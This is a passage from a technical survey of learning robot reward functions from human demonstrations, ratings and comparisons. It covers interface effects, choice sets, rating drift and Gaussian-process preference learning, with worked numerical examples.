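The recorded trajectory contains all these corners and pauses. Suppose the robot records its state ten times a second, and the cup takes one second to pass the laptop. That gives ten states near the laptop. If the owner also stops there for two seconds to change modes, about as long as a change took in the experiment, the recording has 30. Maximum entropy IRL adds up the features of every recorded state, so the pause triples the demonstration's total for closeness to the laptop. Sampling the path at equal distances would remove the pause, but also any real information about speed.

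### Moving the arm by hand

Kinesthetic teaching needs no modes, because a person who holds the arm can move all its joints at once. *How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026) compared it with a joystick and with hand gestures on the same physical tasks, and found it generally the easiest and most efficient, especially where parts had to line up precisely. Akgun, Subramanian and Thomaz also compared it with teleoperation in *Novel Interaction Strategies for Learning from Teleoperation*, and users found teleoperation uncomfortable. In a study by Bobu and colleagues, people guided an arm past a laptop by hand, and most of them gave demonstrations that looked close to optimal.

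Guiding an arm smoothly from start to finish is still difficult. Teachers can instead record only a few positions, called *keyframes*, and let the robot fill in the movement between them. Akgun, Cakmak and colleagues (2012), in *Trajectories and Keyframes for Kinesthetic Teaching*, tested this with 34 students who had no robotics experience. They taught a humanoid robot whose seven-jointed arm compensated for its own weight. Some skills had a clear goal, such as putting a block through a hole or closing the lid of a box. The table shows how well the robot performed these skills afterwards.

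| Way of teaching | Success | Partial success | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous trajectory | 16 | 9 | 9 |
| Keyframes | 9 | 14 | 11 |
| Keyframes, then editing them | 10 | 4 | 8 |
| Editing supplied keyframes that nearly worked | 14 | 6 | 2 |

Only 22 of the students tried the two editing methods, and they tried them last, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Continuous demonstrations took 19 seconds on average and keyframe demonstrations took 34, but the students practised more before recording the continuous ones.

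With keyframes, students often forgot to record the positions that would take the arm around an obstacle, and noticed only when the robot ran into it. For gestures such as a salute, two animation experts rated keyframes higher on all three of their scales, though only the difference in closeness to perfection was significant. Akgun and colleagues attribute the higher ratings partly to the difficulty of moving seven joints smoothly.

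They trained a model of the movement itself, but both kinds of error would also matter when learning a reward function. A continuous recording includes every wobble of the owner's hand. Keyframes leave out the wobble, but if the owner forgets the keyframe that takes the cup around the laptop, the demonstration shows the cup going straight over the laptop.

### Letting software fill in the movement

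Some people can't move a robot arm by hand, including many of those who need one most. *Shared autonomy* lets them keep the joystick and adds help from the robot. The usual approach predicts the person's goal, then blends their input with movement towards that goal, so it gives little help while the prediction is uncertain. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, instead help with all the possible goals at once. Their program works out how probable the person's input would be for each goal $g$, using maximum entropy IRL, and Bayes' rule turns this into a probability $b(g)$. The robot then looks for the action $a$ with the lowest expected cost,

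$$Q(b, a, u) = \sum_g b(g)\, Q_g(x, a, u),$$

where $x$ is the robot's state, $u$ is the person's input and $Q_g$ is the cost of taking the action and then completing goal $g$. If two cups stand ahead of the gripper, one slightly to the left and one slightly to the right, moving forward lowers the cost for both. The robot therefore moves forward even when each cup is equally likely to be the goal.

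Ten people with experience in robotics used both systems to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. They were faster with the new system ($p = 0.006$) and gave less input ($p = 0.021$). Yet their average preference was 2.9 on a scale from 1 (old) to 7 (new), which leans towards the old system but is not significantly different from neutral. One complained that the new system seemed to have a mind of its own. In a longer study, *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017), users had a two-axis joystick and one button, and ranked the new method above blending.

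Assistance makes a reward harder to learn because the trajectory depends partly on the robot's own guess about what the person wants. If the robot guesses that the person wants the left-hand cup and steers towards it, a program that treats the whole movement as evidence will assign that guess a higher probability. Javdani and colleagues avoid this by calculating the probabilities from the person's inputs alone. A program that learns a reward from assisted demonstrations would need to do the same.

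Another approach is to learn what the joystick should do. Losey, Srinivasan and colleagues (2019), in *Controlling Assistive Robots with Learned Latent Actions*, trained a network to compress the velocities of all the joints into two numbers, then reconstruct the velocities from those numbers and the robot's state. The user then supplies the two numbers with the joystick. The same push can move a cup along a shelf in one state and tilt it over a bowl in another. In a simulated task with a five-jointed arm, the reconstruction error of the network given the state was 3.7% of a standard linear method's. Without the state, the network did no better than the linear method.

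Ten people then used the learned controls to position a fork above one of three pieces of food, and succeeded in 44 of 50 trials. They were faster than people who had used shared autonomy in an earlier data set, but a comparison between two separate groups provides weak evidence. In a better-controlled test, 11 people made a simplified apple pie with both the learned controls and a standard method, which used two joysticks and a button to switch between position and rotation. They finished sooner and used the joystick less with the learned controls, which had needed less than seven minutes of kinesthetic demonstrations. But the participants didn't clearly prefer the learned controls, and some said they enjoyed the freedom of the standard method. One participant accidentally turned the arm upside down while pouring flour and couldn't bring it back, because the learned controls became erratic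 in positions that the demonstrations hadn't covered.

*Learning Latent Actions to Control Assistive Robots* (2021) added shared autonomy to the learned controls and included a trial with disabled adults. The approach is somewhat circular for learning a reward, because someone has to demonstrate well before anyone can use the controls, and the user can then show only movements resembling the first demonstrations. If a caregiver always tilted the cup slightly while lifting it, the user may be unable to show a level lift.

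### How a detour becomes a preference

An experiment by Herlant and colleagues showed that an interface can change the path people choose. Participants recruited online moved a dot around a map, using one mode for horizontal movement and another for vertical. On one map, the shorter route to the goal ran through a diagonal tunnel and required many mode changes. When changing modes was instant, nearly all users took the tunnel. When each change took a second, some took the longer route around the obstacle, although the goal was the same and only the delay had changed. Five people used this map, too few to show how common such detours are.

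Suppose the tunnel is 4 units long and needs 4 mode changes, while the way around is 6 units long and needs 1. The person wants a short route and loses 1 point per unit of length. They also lose 1 point per mode change because of the effort it takes. Their total is −8 for the tunnel and −7 for the way around, so under the Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1$ they go around with probability $1/(1 + e^{-1}) = 0.73$.

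The program knows nothing about modes. It assumes that each unit of length costs $w$ points and fits $w$ to the demonstrations:

$$P(\text{around}) = \frac{e^{-6w}}{e^{-4w} + e^{-6w}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{2w}} = 0.73, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w = -0.5.$$

Because the cost is negative, the learned reward gives half a point for every extra unit of length. A robot that optimises this reward will take the longest route available, even though the robot has no modes to change.

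Even if the program accounts for the mode changes, it can't determine $w$ from the joystick demonstrations alone. If each change subtracts $c$ points, the demonstrations show only that $2w - 3c = -1$. The true values, $w = 1$ and $c = 1$, satisfy this equation, but so do $w = -0.5$ and $c = 0$. If the same person could guide the robot by hand, with no modes to change, they would take the tunnel 88% of the time. This gives $w = 1$, and the joystick data then give $c = 1$. The calculation assumes that what the person wants from the robot doesn't depend on the interface.

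The person in this example could have shown the short route with more effort, but others can't show what they want at all. *I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) uses the term *choice set* for the trajectories that a particular person can demonstrate. In one of its examples, someone wants a robot to carry coffee upright but can't avoid spilling at least 75% of it with a joystick.

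Suppose a trajectory can spill 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the coffee. One candidate reward subtracts a point for each quarter spilled, and the other adds one. The table gives the probability of a demonstration that spills 75% under each reward, with $\beta = 1$.

| Trajectories the program thinks possible | Reward for keeping coffee | Reward for spilling | The demonstration favours |
|---|---|---|---|
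| All five | 0.032 | 0.234 | Spilling, by a factor of 7.4 |
| Only 75% and 100% | 0.731 | 0.269 | Keeping coffee, by a factor of 2.7 |

The demonstration is the same in both rows. Ordinary IRL corresponds to the upper row, because it compares the demonstration with everything the robot can do.

A program usually has to estimate a person's choice set. Jonnavittula and Losey argue that it is safer to underestimate the person's abilities than to overestimate them, assuming the person always shows the best trajectory they can. A program that overestimates them can learn the wrong reward with complete confidence, while one that underestimates them at worst learns nothing. In the extreme case, the estimated choice set contains only the trajectory the person showed, so every reward is consistent with the demonstration.

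People try to show good trajectories, so waiting for them to reveal their limits takes too long. With two possible trajectories and $\beta = 5$, the chance of seeing the worse one in 50 demonstrations is at most 29%. Jonnavittula and Losey therefore generate the alternatives by making noisy or simpler versions of the demonstrations. A noisy version of a 75% spill will often spill more, so the program infers that the person was trying to keep the coffee in. In simulations and a user study, this recovered people's objectives better than existing methods did. But it is a cautious default. A skilled user who tilts the cup on purpose could easily have kept it upright, and leaving that option out discards the best evidence that the tilt was deliberate.

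### Drivers who want a more cautious car

Even a person with perfect control may demonstrate something other than what they want from a machine. Driving is a useful test because most adults can already control a car. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) recorded 15 students in a driving simulator. In a later session, the students rode as passengers while the simulated car drove in four styles: their own, another participant's, an aggressive one and a defensive one. The researchers changed the scenery and smoothed the recordings so that people wouldn't recognise their own driving.

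Nine of the 15 participants preferred another driving style to their own on at least one of the four tasks, and the preferred styles were more defensive than their own overall ($p = 0.012$). On each task, between 80% and 93% of participants chose the style they believed was closest to their own, but between 46% and 67% were wrong about which style that was. The defensiveness of the style they thought was theirs had a correlation of 0.86 with that of the style they preferred, but only 0.40 with that of their real style.

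The evidence for a general preference for caution is modest. The difference was significant on only two of the four tasks, and the statistical test treated each person's answers on different tasks as independent, which makes the evidence from 15 people look stronger than it is. The simulator didn't move, so participants couldn't feel the car brake or turn. They could also choose only among four styles, which may not have included the one they would have liked most.

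Still, the experiment identifies a problem that better controls can't solve. An IRL program might infer exactly how much distance a person likes to keep while driving, but the same person might want a different distance as a passenger. The demonstrations can't reveal this difference because the person is in control in all of them. Bıyık and colleagues cite the study as a reason to ask for comparisons, since people can then judge the car's behaviour as passengers.

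### Why behaviour alone cannot separate goals from mistakes

In both the spilled coffee and the detour examples, it is unclear whether the person meant to do what they did. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that we can't tell from behaviour without further assumptions. The paper describes a person by a reward $R$ and a *planner* $p$, a rule that turns any reward into behaviour and includes all the person's skills, habits and biases. The program has access only to the resulting policy, $\pi = p(R)$.

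For any policy and any reward, there is some planner, or way of turning rewards into actions, that would produce that policy from that reward. Suppose the owner always carries the cup around the laptop. At least three explanations predict the same movements. The owner may want to protect the laptop and plan well. They may want to ruin it but plan so badly that they always do the opposite of what would achieve that. Or they may want nothing and move the cup that way out of habit.

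This ambiguity is worse than the one in the corridor with the locked room, where opening the door revealed what the expert wanted. Here, a planner that perfectly minimised the opposite reward would behave just like a good planner in every environment. Without assumptions about the planner, any policy the robot follows has a loss of at least half the worst possible under some reward that fits the behaviour.

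The perverse explanation is barely more complicated than a realistic account of someone's wishes and biases, since turning one into the other takes only two minus signs, one for the planner and one for the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Applying an explanation's planner to its reward produces the behaviour, so a program that describes the explanation needs only a few extra instructions to produce the behaviour too. No explanation can therefore be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The explanation that the person wants nothing and just acts this way comes very close to that minimum. A realistic account contains more information, so it should be longer.

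Part of this argument is informal, because the length of a program depends on the programming language, and a language designed for the purpose could give the realistic account the shortest description. The conclusion is only that a program needs some assumption about how people plan, and every method in use has one. The Boltzmann model assumes that people choose better options more often. Jonnavittula and Losey assume that people did about as well as they could. The two-interface calculation assumes that the person wants the same thing with either interface. These assumptions can be reasonable, but demonstrations can't confirm them all, so a person has to decide which to accept.

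### Learning without an optimal demonstrator

One way to supply such an assumption is to state how bad each demonstrator might be. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, give each demonstrator $k$ a number $\epsilon_k$, the most by which their policy could fall short of the best one under the true reward. A reward $r$ is then acceptable if

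$$\max_{\pi} V_r(\pi) - V_r(\pi_k) \le \epsilon_k \quad\text{for every demonstrator } k,$$

where $V_r(\pi)$ is the average return of policy $\pi$ under $r$. The method needs no Boltzmann model and no demonstrator who is close to optimal.

In the tunnel example, suppose the penalty per unit of length, $w$, lies between −1 and 1. One person uses the joystick and always goes around. Treating this person as optimal ($\epsilon = 0$) would leave only $w \le 0$, which excludes the true value of 1. Setting $\epsilon = 2$ keeps every value of $w$, including the true one, so the program has learned nothing yet. Now a second person guides the robot by hand through the tunnel, with $\epsilon = 0.2$. If $w$ were negative, the tunnel would be worse than the way around by $2|w|$, so $w$ can't be below −0.1, which rules out almost all the rewards that favour detours.

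Each new demonstrator can only shrink the set of acceptable rewards. Kim and colleagues prove that the set can approach the rewards that make the best policy optimal even if every demonstrator is poor, provided that their demonstrations together rule out each wrong reward. They tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 shortcuts, where each simulated demonstrator knew about only one shortcut. They measured how far the truly best policy fell short of optimal under the learned reward (0 is perfect). With one demonstrator, the shortfall was 0.389 for the new method and 0.564 for maximum entropy IRL. With 20 demonstrators, the shortfalls were 0.043 and 0.550. Maximum entropy IRL hardly improved because it fitted the average behaviour, and on average the demonstrators missed nearly every shortcut.

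An experiment with a small language model had a similar result. Five simulated demonstrators could each use one of five arithmetic tools and made errors with the others. The learned scores ranked a correct answer above a nearly correct one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. Maximum entropy IRL averaged 32%, which is worse than guessing.

It helped that these demonstrators had different weaknesses. If every operator uses the same joystick and avoids the same tunnel, a learner can't tell from their demonstrations that the tunnel is better. The values of $\epsilon_k$ also have to be chosen. A value that is too small can exclude the true reward, while large values allow so many rewards that the result depends more on how one is chosen than on the data. Even with good values, a reward that is the same everywhere is always acceptable. To avoid it, Kim and colleagues choose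 the reward under which the demonstrators outperform a known poor policy by the most. They suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking performance on separate data, but acknowledge that better methods for setting the limits are still needed.

### Whether newer interfaces solve the problem

Virtual-reality controllers and *spacemice* are now practical alternatives to joysticks with two or three axes for controlling an arm from a distance. A virtual-reality controller measures the position and rotation of the operator's hand, and a spacemouse is a knob that can be pushed and twisted in six directions. Either one can set all six numbers for the gripper at once, and a button can open and close the gripper, so the operator doesn't have to change modes.

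*How to Train Your Robots?* (2025) compared both devices with kinesthetic teaching. Its 12 participants, all students of computer science or engineering, practised with each method until they felt confident. They needed less practice with kinesthetic teaching than with the two devices ($p = 0.038$) and preferred it for controlling the robot, but they preferred the devices for collecting data on a large scale. Moving an arm by hand is easier to learn, but the demonstrator has to stand beside the robot and push it through every repetition. The study found no significant differences between the two devices.

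The size of current data sets, such as the one used for Robometer, also suggests that the difficulty is manageable. The joystick studies don't show that people can't demonstrate tasks on arms with seven joints.

But a demonstration can succeed at a task without accurately showing what the operator prefers. If an operator steers an arm along a roundabout route to put a plate in a rack, a policy trained to copy the motion will still work, just a little slowly. A reward function inferred from the same trajectory may score roundabout routes more highly, even in tasks where the detour is longer or dangerous. *How to Train Your Robots?* used the students' demonstrations to train policies, which is also how most large collections of robot demonstrations are used, and Robometer is trained to estimate progress towards finishing a task. The studies of joysticks, keyframes and hand guidance also measured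 time, effort and success, so they show that some interfaces are much harder to use than others, but not how much error each one adds to a learned reward.

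## How reliably people can score behaviour with numbers

A person who can't steer a robot well may still be able to watch it and judge the result. The most direct judgement is a number, such as 8 out of 10 for a path that carries the coffee cup around the laptop. If such numbers were reliable, learning a reward would be ordinary regression. For a linear reward, the program would choose the weights $w$ and a constant $b$ that minimise

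$$\sum_i \big(y_i - b - w\cdot f(\tau_i)\big)^2,$$

where $y_i$ is the score of trajectory $\tau_i$ and $f(\tau_i)$ lists its feature totals. If paths with clearances of 1, 2 and 3 get scores of 2, 5 and 8, each unit of clearance is worth 3 points. The program doesn't have to consider every other path the person could have taken, as it does under the Boltzmann model. The person can also score bad paths that no expert would demonstrate.

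Researchers often avoid asking people for scores. Bobu and colleagues designed feature traces after rejecting the simpler idea of asking people for a feature's value in each state. They write that humans are "notoriously unreliable at quantifying their preferences", and cite Darius Braziunas and Craig Boutilier (2008) on eliciting utilities, which are numbers for how much someone values an outcome. *DQN-TAMER* (2018) favours "good" or "bad" over fine-grained scores because a scorer has to understand the task well and judge it objectively. These reasons explain the design choices but don't show how large the errors are. Later experiments have measured some of these errors, several of which also affect other kinds of feedback.

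### No shared zero or unit

A score of 5 has no fixed meaning, and neither does the gap between a 5 and a 7. This matters little when one person gives all the scores consistently. The constant $b$ accounts for where that person puts zero, and a different unit only rescales the reward, which leaves the best policy unchanged.

Leaving out $b$ can distort the learned reward when trajectories differ in length. Suppose a scorer gives 5 to two mediocre runs, one of 10 steps and one of 20, and the program treats each score as a sum of equal step rewards. Least squares then gives 0.3 points per step, so the robot gets more reward the longer it continues. Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, had a related problem with TAMER, an algorithm that uses a person's feedback on each action as a reward. TAMER performs poorly when no feedback is negative, so they subtracted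 5 from every score before training.

Scorers may also space the points on a scale unevenly. Yu and colleagues point out that the step from 3 to 5 may not feel the same size to a scorer as the step from 5 to 7, although regression treats the two as equal.

Pooling several people's scores is harder. Yu and colleagues recruited 90 crowdworkers to watch the same clips of a robot arm trying to press a button. Half of them scored each action from 0 to 10, and the other half called it good or bad. On average, a scorer's answers differed significantly from those of 84% of the other scorers, compared with 58% in the good-or-bad group.

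A program can give each person's scores a separate zero and unit, but people may also reward different things. In *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies*, Georgiou, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 36 people score a robot from 1 to 10 as it played Set, a game in which the player looks for three cards that satisfy certain rules. A wrong selection can be nearly right because it includes cards from the solution or because it satisfies some of the rules. In a regression on each person's scores, nine people gave significant weight only to the cards, seven only to the rules and 20 to both.

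Georgiou and colleagues then used each person's fitted formula to score 10 million simulated selections and trained a neural network on each resulting set of scores. On new boards, the networks found the right cards between 3.2% and 100% of the time, with an average of 62.9%, compared with 1.8% for guessing. The formulas contained no random error, so inconsistent scoring can't explain the spread. Asking people to compare selections instead of scoring them would not remove this problem, because people who value different things would also disagree about which of two wrong selections is better.

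### Drift

Yu and colleagues showed participants the 100 clips twice in a row without telling them. The table shows how often people gave the same answer both times, and how often they would be expected to if they chose every answer at random with equal probability.

| Type of answer | Agreement with own earlier answer | Random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Good or bad | 76.3% | 50% |
| Score, exactly the same | 25.2% | 9.1% |
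| Score, within 1 point | 58.2% | 25.6% |
| Score, within 2 points | 77.7% | 40.5% |

Scores look very unreliable if only exact matches count. If scores within 2 points also count as matches, people who gave scores agreed with themselves about as often as people who rated behaviour good or bad, and by a somewhat wider margin over chance. These margins are rough because people favour some answers over others, which raises chance agreement in both groups.

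Some of the disagreement came from a shift in standards. Between the two showings, 41 of the 45 scorers changed their average score by more than half a point, 25 upwards and 16 downwards. The change in answers was statistically significant for 27 scorers and for 15 people in the good-or-bad group. A finer scale makes a shift easier to detect, so this doesn't prove that the scorers' standards moved more than the other group's. But standards shifted even though the whole session took about half an hour and the task was very simple.

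Drift is most harmful when the robot's behaviour changes at the same time. Suppose the coffee cup's owner cares only about clearance from the laptop and scores three runs in the following order.

| Run | Clearance | Side of the laptop | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Left | 9 |
| 2 | 3 | Right | 10 |
| 3 | 2 | Right | 6 |

Runs 1 and 3 are equally good, but the owner gave run 1 a 9 because it was the first good run, and run 3 a 6 after seeing a better one. If clearance is the program's only feature, least squares averages these two scores and predicts 7.5 for a clearance of 2. It predicts 10 for a clearance of 3, so it still ranks the runs correctly.

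If the program also has a feature for passing on the left, it can fit all three scores exactly:

$$\text{score} = -2 + 4\times\text{clearance} + 3\times\text{left}.$$

The change in the owner's standards shows up in the reward as a preference for the left side. A robot that optimises this reward will give up to 0.75 units of clearance to pass on the left. Because the reward fits the data perfectly, the error can't be detected from the fit.

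A comparison would have recorded that run 2 was better than each of the others. The owner would have had no reason to prefer run 1 or run 3 over the other. A single forced choice between them might still favour the left side by chance, but repeated choices would split about evenly and pull the weight on the left side towards zero. In a comparison, the owner judges both runs by the same standard, even if that standard changes from day to day.

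More scores wouldn't necessarily correct the error. A robot that learns while someone scores it may try the left side early and the right side later, so its behaviour changes along with the scorer's standards. Scoring recorded runs in a random order breaks this link. *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (2023) instead shows the user four earlier runs with their scores, which the user can revise. This makes scoring partly a matter of comparison. In a small trial, about 300 scores were enough to train a simulated robot to press a button.

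### Bunching at a few values

People don't use a scale evenly. The participants in the Set experiment used 7.3 of the ten available numbers on average, and at least one used only four. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) reports a study in which eight people could choose how many rating classes to use for two simulated robots. They used from 4 to 12 classes, and some people put only one trajectory in certain classes.

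When people's ratings bunch on a few values, each answer carries less information. If people use four ratings equally often, each answer carries 2 bits, but if 70% of answers fall on one rating and 10% on each of the others, each carries only 1.36 bits. Bunching also hides differences where they matter most, among the top-rated paths. If the owner gives 10 to every path that avoids the laptop, the scores don't show which of those paths is best, and someone who has already given a 10 has no higher score left for a better run.

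The problem can grow as the robot improves and more of its runs get the same rating. White, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, warn that such lopsided ratings can harm learning. They suggest using ratings for fast early learning, then comparisons to separate runs with the same rating.

### Dividing one score among many steps

A score for a whole trajectory gives one equation, but the reward for each step is unknown. If a three-step path scores 6, its step rewards could be (2, 2, 2), (0, 0, 6) or (10, −4, 0). A linear reward has fewer unknowns. Comparisons between whole trajectories leave the same ambiguity, so it isn't a reason to prefer comparisons to scores.

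Scoring each action separately avoids the division, but then the program has to be designed around what the person is scoring. When the button-pressing arm turns back towards the button after a mistake, a person might score the movement itself, the arm's chance of success from there, or how much better the movement is than the alternatives. Learning algorithms differ in which of these they take the score to mean. Yu and colleagues calculated how closely people's answers followed three such quantities and found no significant difference in this between numerical scores and good-or-bad answers.

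Timing adds another error when people give feedback while the robot is moving, because a person who reacts late may appear to be judging the next action. *DQN-TAMER* reports that existing algorithms that ignored this delay could learn worse with human feedback than without it, and that modelling the delay as random fixed the problem.

### Modelling the noise

Daniel, Viering and colleagues (2014), in *Active Reward Learning*, accepted that ratings are noisy and made the noise part of the model. They summarised each trajectory by a few measured outcomes $o$ and assumed

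$$y = R(o) + \eta, \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2),$$

where $R$ is a Gaussian process and $\eta$ is an error with variance $\sigma^2$, which the program estimates from the data. The program asks for a rating only when its uncertainty about an outcome is large compared with this noise.

Take the two equally good runs with scores of 9 and 6. Suppose the program starts with an expected score of 5 and a variance of 9, and estimates the noise variance as 4.5. The average of the two ratings is 7.5, with a noise variance of $4.5/2 = 2.25$. The new estimate is

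$$5 + \frac{9}{9 + 2.25}\,(7.5 - 5) = 7,$$

with a standard deviation of about 1.3. The program doesn't fully trust either score, and it knows roughly how wrong it might be.

Daniel and colleagues tested the method on a robot hand with 15 joints, which had to grasp a small, heavy box without seeing it. An expert rated some of the grasps between −1,000 and 1,000, and the program modelled the reward from the forces at the fingertips. The robot learned a stable grasp that kept the box upright in all three trials, with 6, 12 and 27 ratings. The last trial needed more ratings because a thumb joint failed and the robot had to find a new grasp. The robot then used the reward from the first trial to learn to grasp a wooden pestle without further ratings. Daniel, Viering and colleagues (2015) later applied the approach to a real robot that had to swing up a pendulum.

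Such a small number of ratings was enough partly because the researchers had already chosen suitable features. In a simulated task where an arm was meant to pass through two points, five ratings led to worse performance than five demonstrations analysed with maximum entropy IRL (971 against 994). With 20 of each, ratings did slightly better (999 against 996), though the demonstrations only passed near the points.

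The noise model also assumes that errors are independent and average out to zero, but drift violates both assumptions. If the owner's standards have risen permanently, every later score will be too low by the same amount, and the program will assign more confidence to the wrong value as scores accumulate.

Yu and colleagues used a different correction, STEADY, which sorts each person's scores into a good group and a bad group as they arrive. A new score joins whichever group keeps the two furthest apart, and it counts for more if it lies far from the other group. A 6 can therefore count as bad from a generous scorer and good from a strict one. They trained one model on each participant's feedback and ran it ten times on the real arm. Possible totals ranged from −50 to 14, and models trained with STEADY earned on average 4.22 points more than those trained on good-or-bad answers and 5.12 more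 than those trained on raw scores. The scores evidently contained useful information that the program could not use in raw form, though the test covered only one simple task.

### Ratings against comparisons

A rating can carry more information than a comparison, which gives at most one bit. Daniel and colleagues cite a review by the psychologist George Miller, which estimated that people can tell apart about 3 to 15 levels of a stimulus that varies in one dimension, or 1.6 to 3.9 bits. A rating also shows whether a run is good at all, whereas a comparison between two runs that both spill the coffee only shows which spill was smaller.

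White and colleagues tested ratings against comparisons in a study with 20 people, who taught simulated robots to run, swim or do a backflip. Each person spent 30 minutes giving ratings and 30 minutes giving comparisons, in random order. They gave 14.0 ratings a minute and 8.7 comparisons a minute. On the running and swimming tasks, robots taught with ratings performed as well as or better than those taught with comparisons. Participants found rating less demanding, though they liked the two methods equally.

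However, the ratings in this study had only two classes, good and bad. The result supports judging one run at a time, but it doesn't show that people can use a ten-point scale. White and colleagues tested finer scales by having one of their own team rate a simulated running robot using two to eight classes. Learning went better with three to seven classes than with two or eight, but one rater and three trials per setting provide only weak evidence about the best number.

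Kharyal and colleagues use only the order of the ratings. Their program takes one trajectory from each rating class, ranks them by predicted return, and penalises the squared difference between rank and class. If three trajectories have ratings of 1, 2 and 0 but predicted ranks of 0, 2 and 1, the loss is $(1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.67$. The distances between ratings don't affect the loss, so the ratings don't need to be evenly spaced.

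If the ratings have no errors, the method provably finds exactly the rewards that order the classes correctly. The coffee example doesn't meet that condition, because the 9 and the 6 put two equally good runs in different classes, so using only the order of the ratings doesn't correct drift.

The eight participants in Kharyal and colleagues' study gave 100 ratings per task and reported a workload of 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7. Their method learned faster and performed better than White and colleagues' method on both tasks, and only slightly worse than it did with simulated ratings. Participants often gave different ratings to trajectories that the task's built-in reward scored alike. Kharyal and colleagues take this as a sign of preferences that the built-in reward misses, but drift would produce the same pattern. The study did not include comparisons. In separate simulations, the method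 matched or beat three comparison methods given the same number of answers, but the simulated ratings came straight from the true reward, so they had no human errors.

Some methods combine scores with choices. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) shows people two trajectories and has them move a slider to indicate how strongly they prefer one. This improved learning significantly compared with a plain choice, both in simulation and with real users. The users found the plain choice only slightly easier. People still have to decide how strong a preference each slider position represents, but they can see both trajectories, so they don't have to remember an earlier standard.

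### Rewards that experts write by hand

Engineers who tune a reward function by trial and error also have to put numbers on behaviour, and even experts make mistakes. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Serena Booth and colleagues found that experts tuned rewards too closely to one learning algorithm. The experts also tended to judge each state and action by itself, although the algorithm maximises the total reward.

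The second mistake can happen in the coffee task if someone gives 1 point for each step with the cup clear of the laptop and 5 points for setting it down at the end, because delivery seems worth five times as much as a safe step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the best policy under this reward never delivers the coffee. Holding the cup in a safe place forever is worth 10 points, while setting it down after $t$ safe steps is worth $10 - 5\times 0.9^t$, which is always less.

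Daniel and colleagues also tried a hand-written reward for their grasping robot, based on the total force at the fingertips. The robot learned to pick up the box reliably but didn't keep it upright, and they note that it is hard to express "upright" in terms of forces. An expert watching the grasp can give a lower score when the box is tilted.

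## Learning a flexible reward from comparisons

To make a comparison, the laptop's owner watches the arm carry the cup along two paths and says which is better, without having to demonstrate the task or give a numerical score. Bıyık and colleagues designed their 2020 method, which fits a Gaussian process to these answers, to address all four difficulties at once. After each answer, the program updates its estimate of the reward and looks for the pair of trajectories whose comparison should provide the most information.

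### From a choice to a reward

The program describes each trajectory by a short list of features $x$, such as the speed and angle of a golf shot, and gives the trajectory as a whole a reward $f(x)$. People sometimes pick the worse of two trajectories, so Bıyık and colleagues use a *probit model* of the choice:

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{f(x_A) - f(x_B)}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right).$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$, and $\sigma$ sets how noisy the person's choices are. If $\sqrt2\,\sigma = 1$, a person picks the better trajectory 84% of the time when the rewards differ by 1 and 98% of the time when they differ by 2. The Boltzmann model gives a similar S-shaped curve. The choice probabilities depend only on the difference in reward, so the program sets the reward of one arbitrary reference trajectory to 0.

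Bayes' rule then combines the answers with the Gaussian process. The exact result is no longer a Gaussian process, because the probit curve doesn't have the shape of a normal distribution. Bıyık and colleagues therefore use a *Laplace approximation*. The program finds the most probable rewards $f$ for the trajectories the person has seen by maximising

$$\sum_i \log\Phi\left(\frac{f(x_i^{\text{chosen}}) - f(x_i^{\text{rejected}})}{\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right) - \tfrac12 f^\top K^{-1} f,$$

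where $K$ is the matrix of kernel values between those trajectories. It then replaces the true distribution with a normal one that has the same peak and the same curvature there.

Suppose the rewards of two very different paths, A and B, start out independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and $\sqrt2\,\sigma = 1$. After the owner picks A over B, the most probable rewards are 0.38 for A and −0.38 for B, and the standard deviation of their difference falls from 1.41 to 1.03. Now take a third path, which the owner has never seen, whose reward has a correlation of 0.8 with A's and 0 with B's. Its expected reward rises from 0 to 0.31.

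### Choosing the next question

An answer to a two-way question carries at most one bit, so a careless choice of questions wastes the person's time. Bıyık and colleagues pick the pair with the highest expected information about the reward:

$$I = H(q) - E_f\big[H(q \mid f)\big].$$

$H$ is entropy, which measures uncertainty about the person's answer $q$ in bits. The first term is the program's uncertainty about the answer. The second is how unsure the person would be, averaged over the rewards that are still plausible. A good question is therefore one that the person can answer easily but whose answer the program can't predict.

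Let $\delta$ be the difference between the two expected rewards and $g$ the variance of that difference. The first term is $h\big(\Phi(\delta/\sqrt{2\sigma^2+g})\big)$, where $h(p)$ is the entropy of an event with probability $p$. For the second term, $h(\Phi(z))$ is very close to $\exp(-z^2/(\pi\ln 2))$, and averaging this over the possible differences in reward gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{C}{C+g}}\;\exp\left(-\frac{\delta^2}{2(C+g)}\right), \qquad C = \pi\ln(2)\,\sigma^2.$$

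The paper's formula has $C+2g$ in place of both $C+g$ and $2(C+g)$, which corresponds to a less noisy person than the one in the first term. The table uses the version above, again with $\sqrt2\,\sigma = 1$.

| Pair of paths | $\delta$ | $g$ | Program's uncertainty | Person's expected uncertainty | Information in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A path and itself | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Two nearly identical paths | 0 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.978 | 0.022 |
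| A likely winner and a likely loser | 2 | 0.5 | 0.292 | 0.235 | 0.057 |
| Two very different, unknown paths | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.594 | 0.406 |

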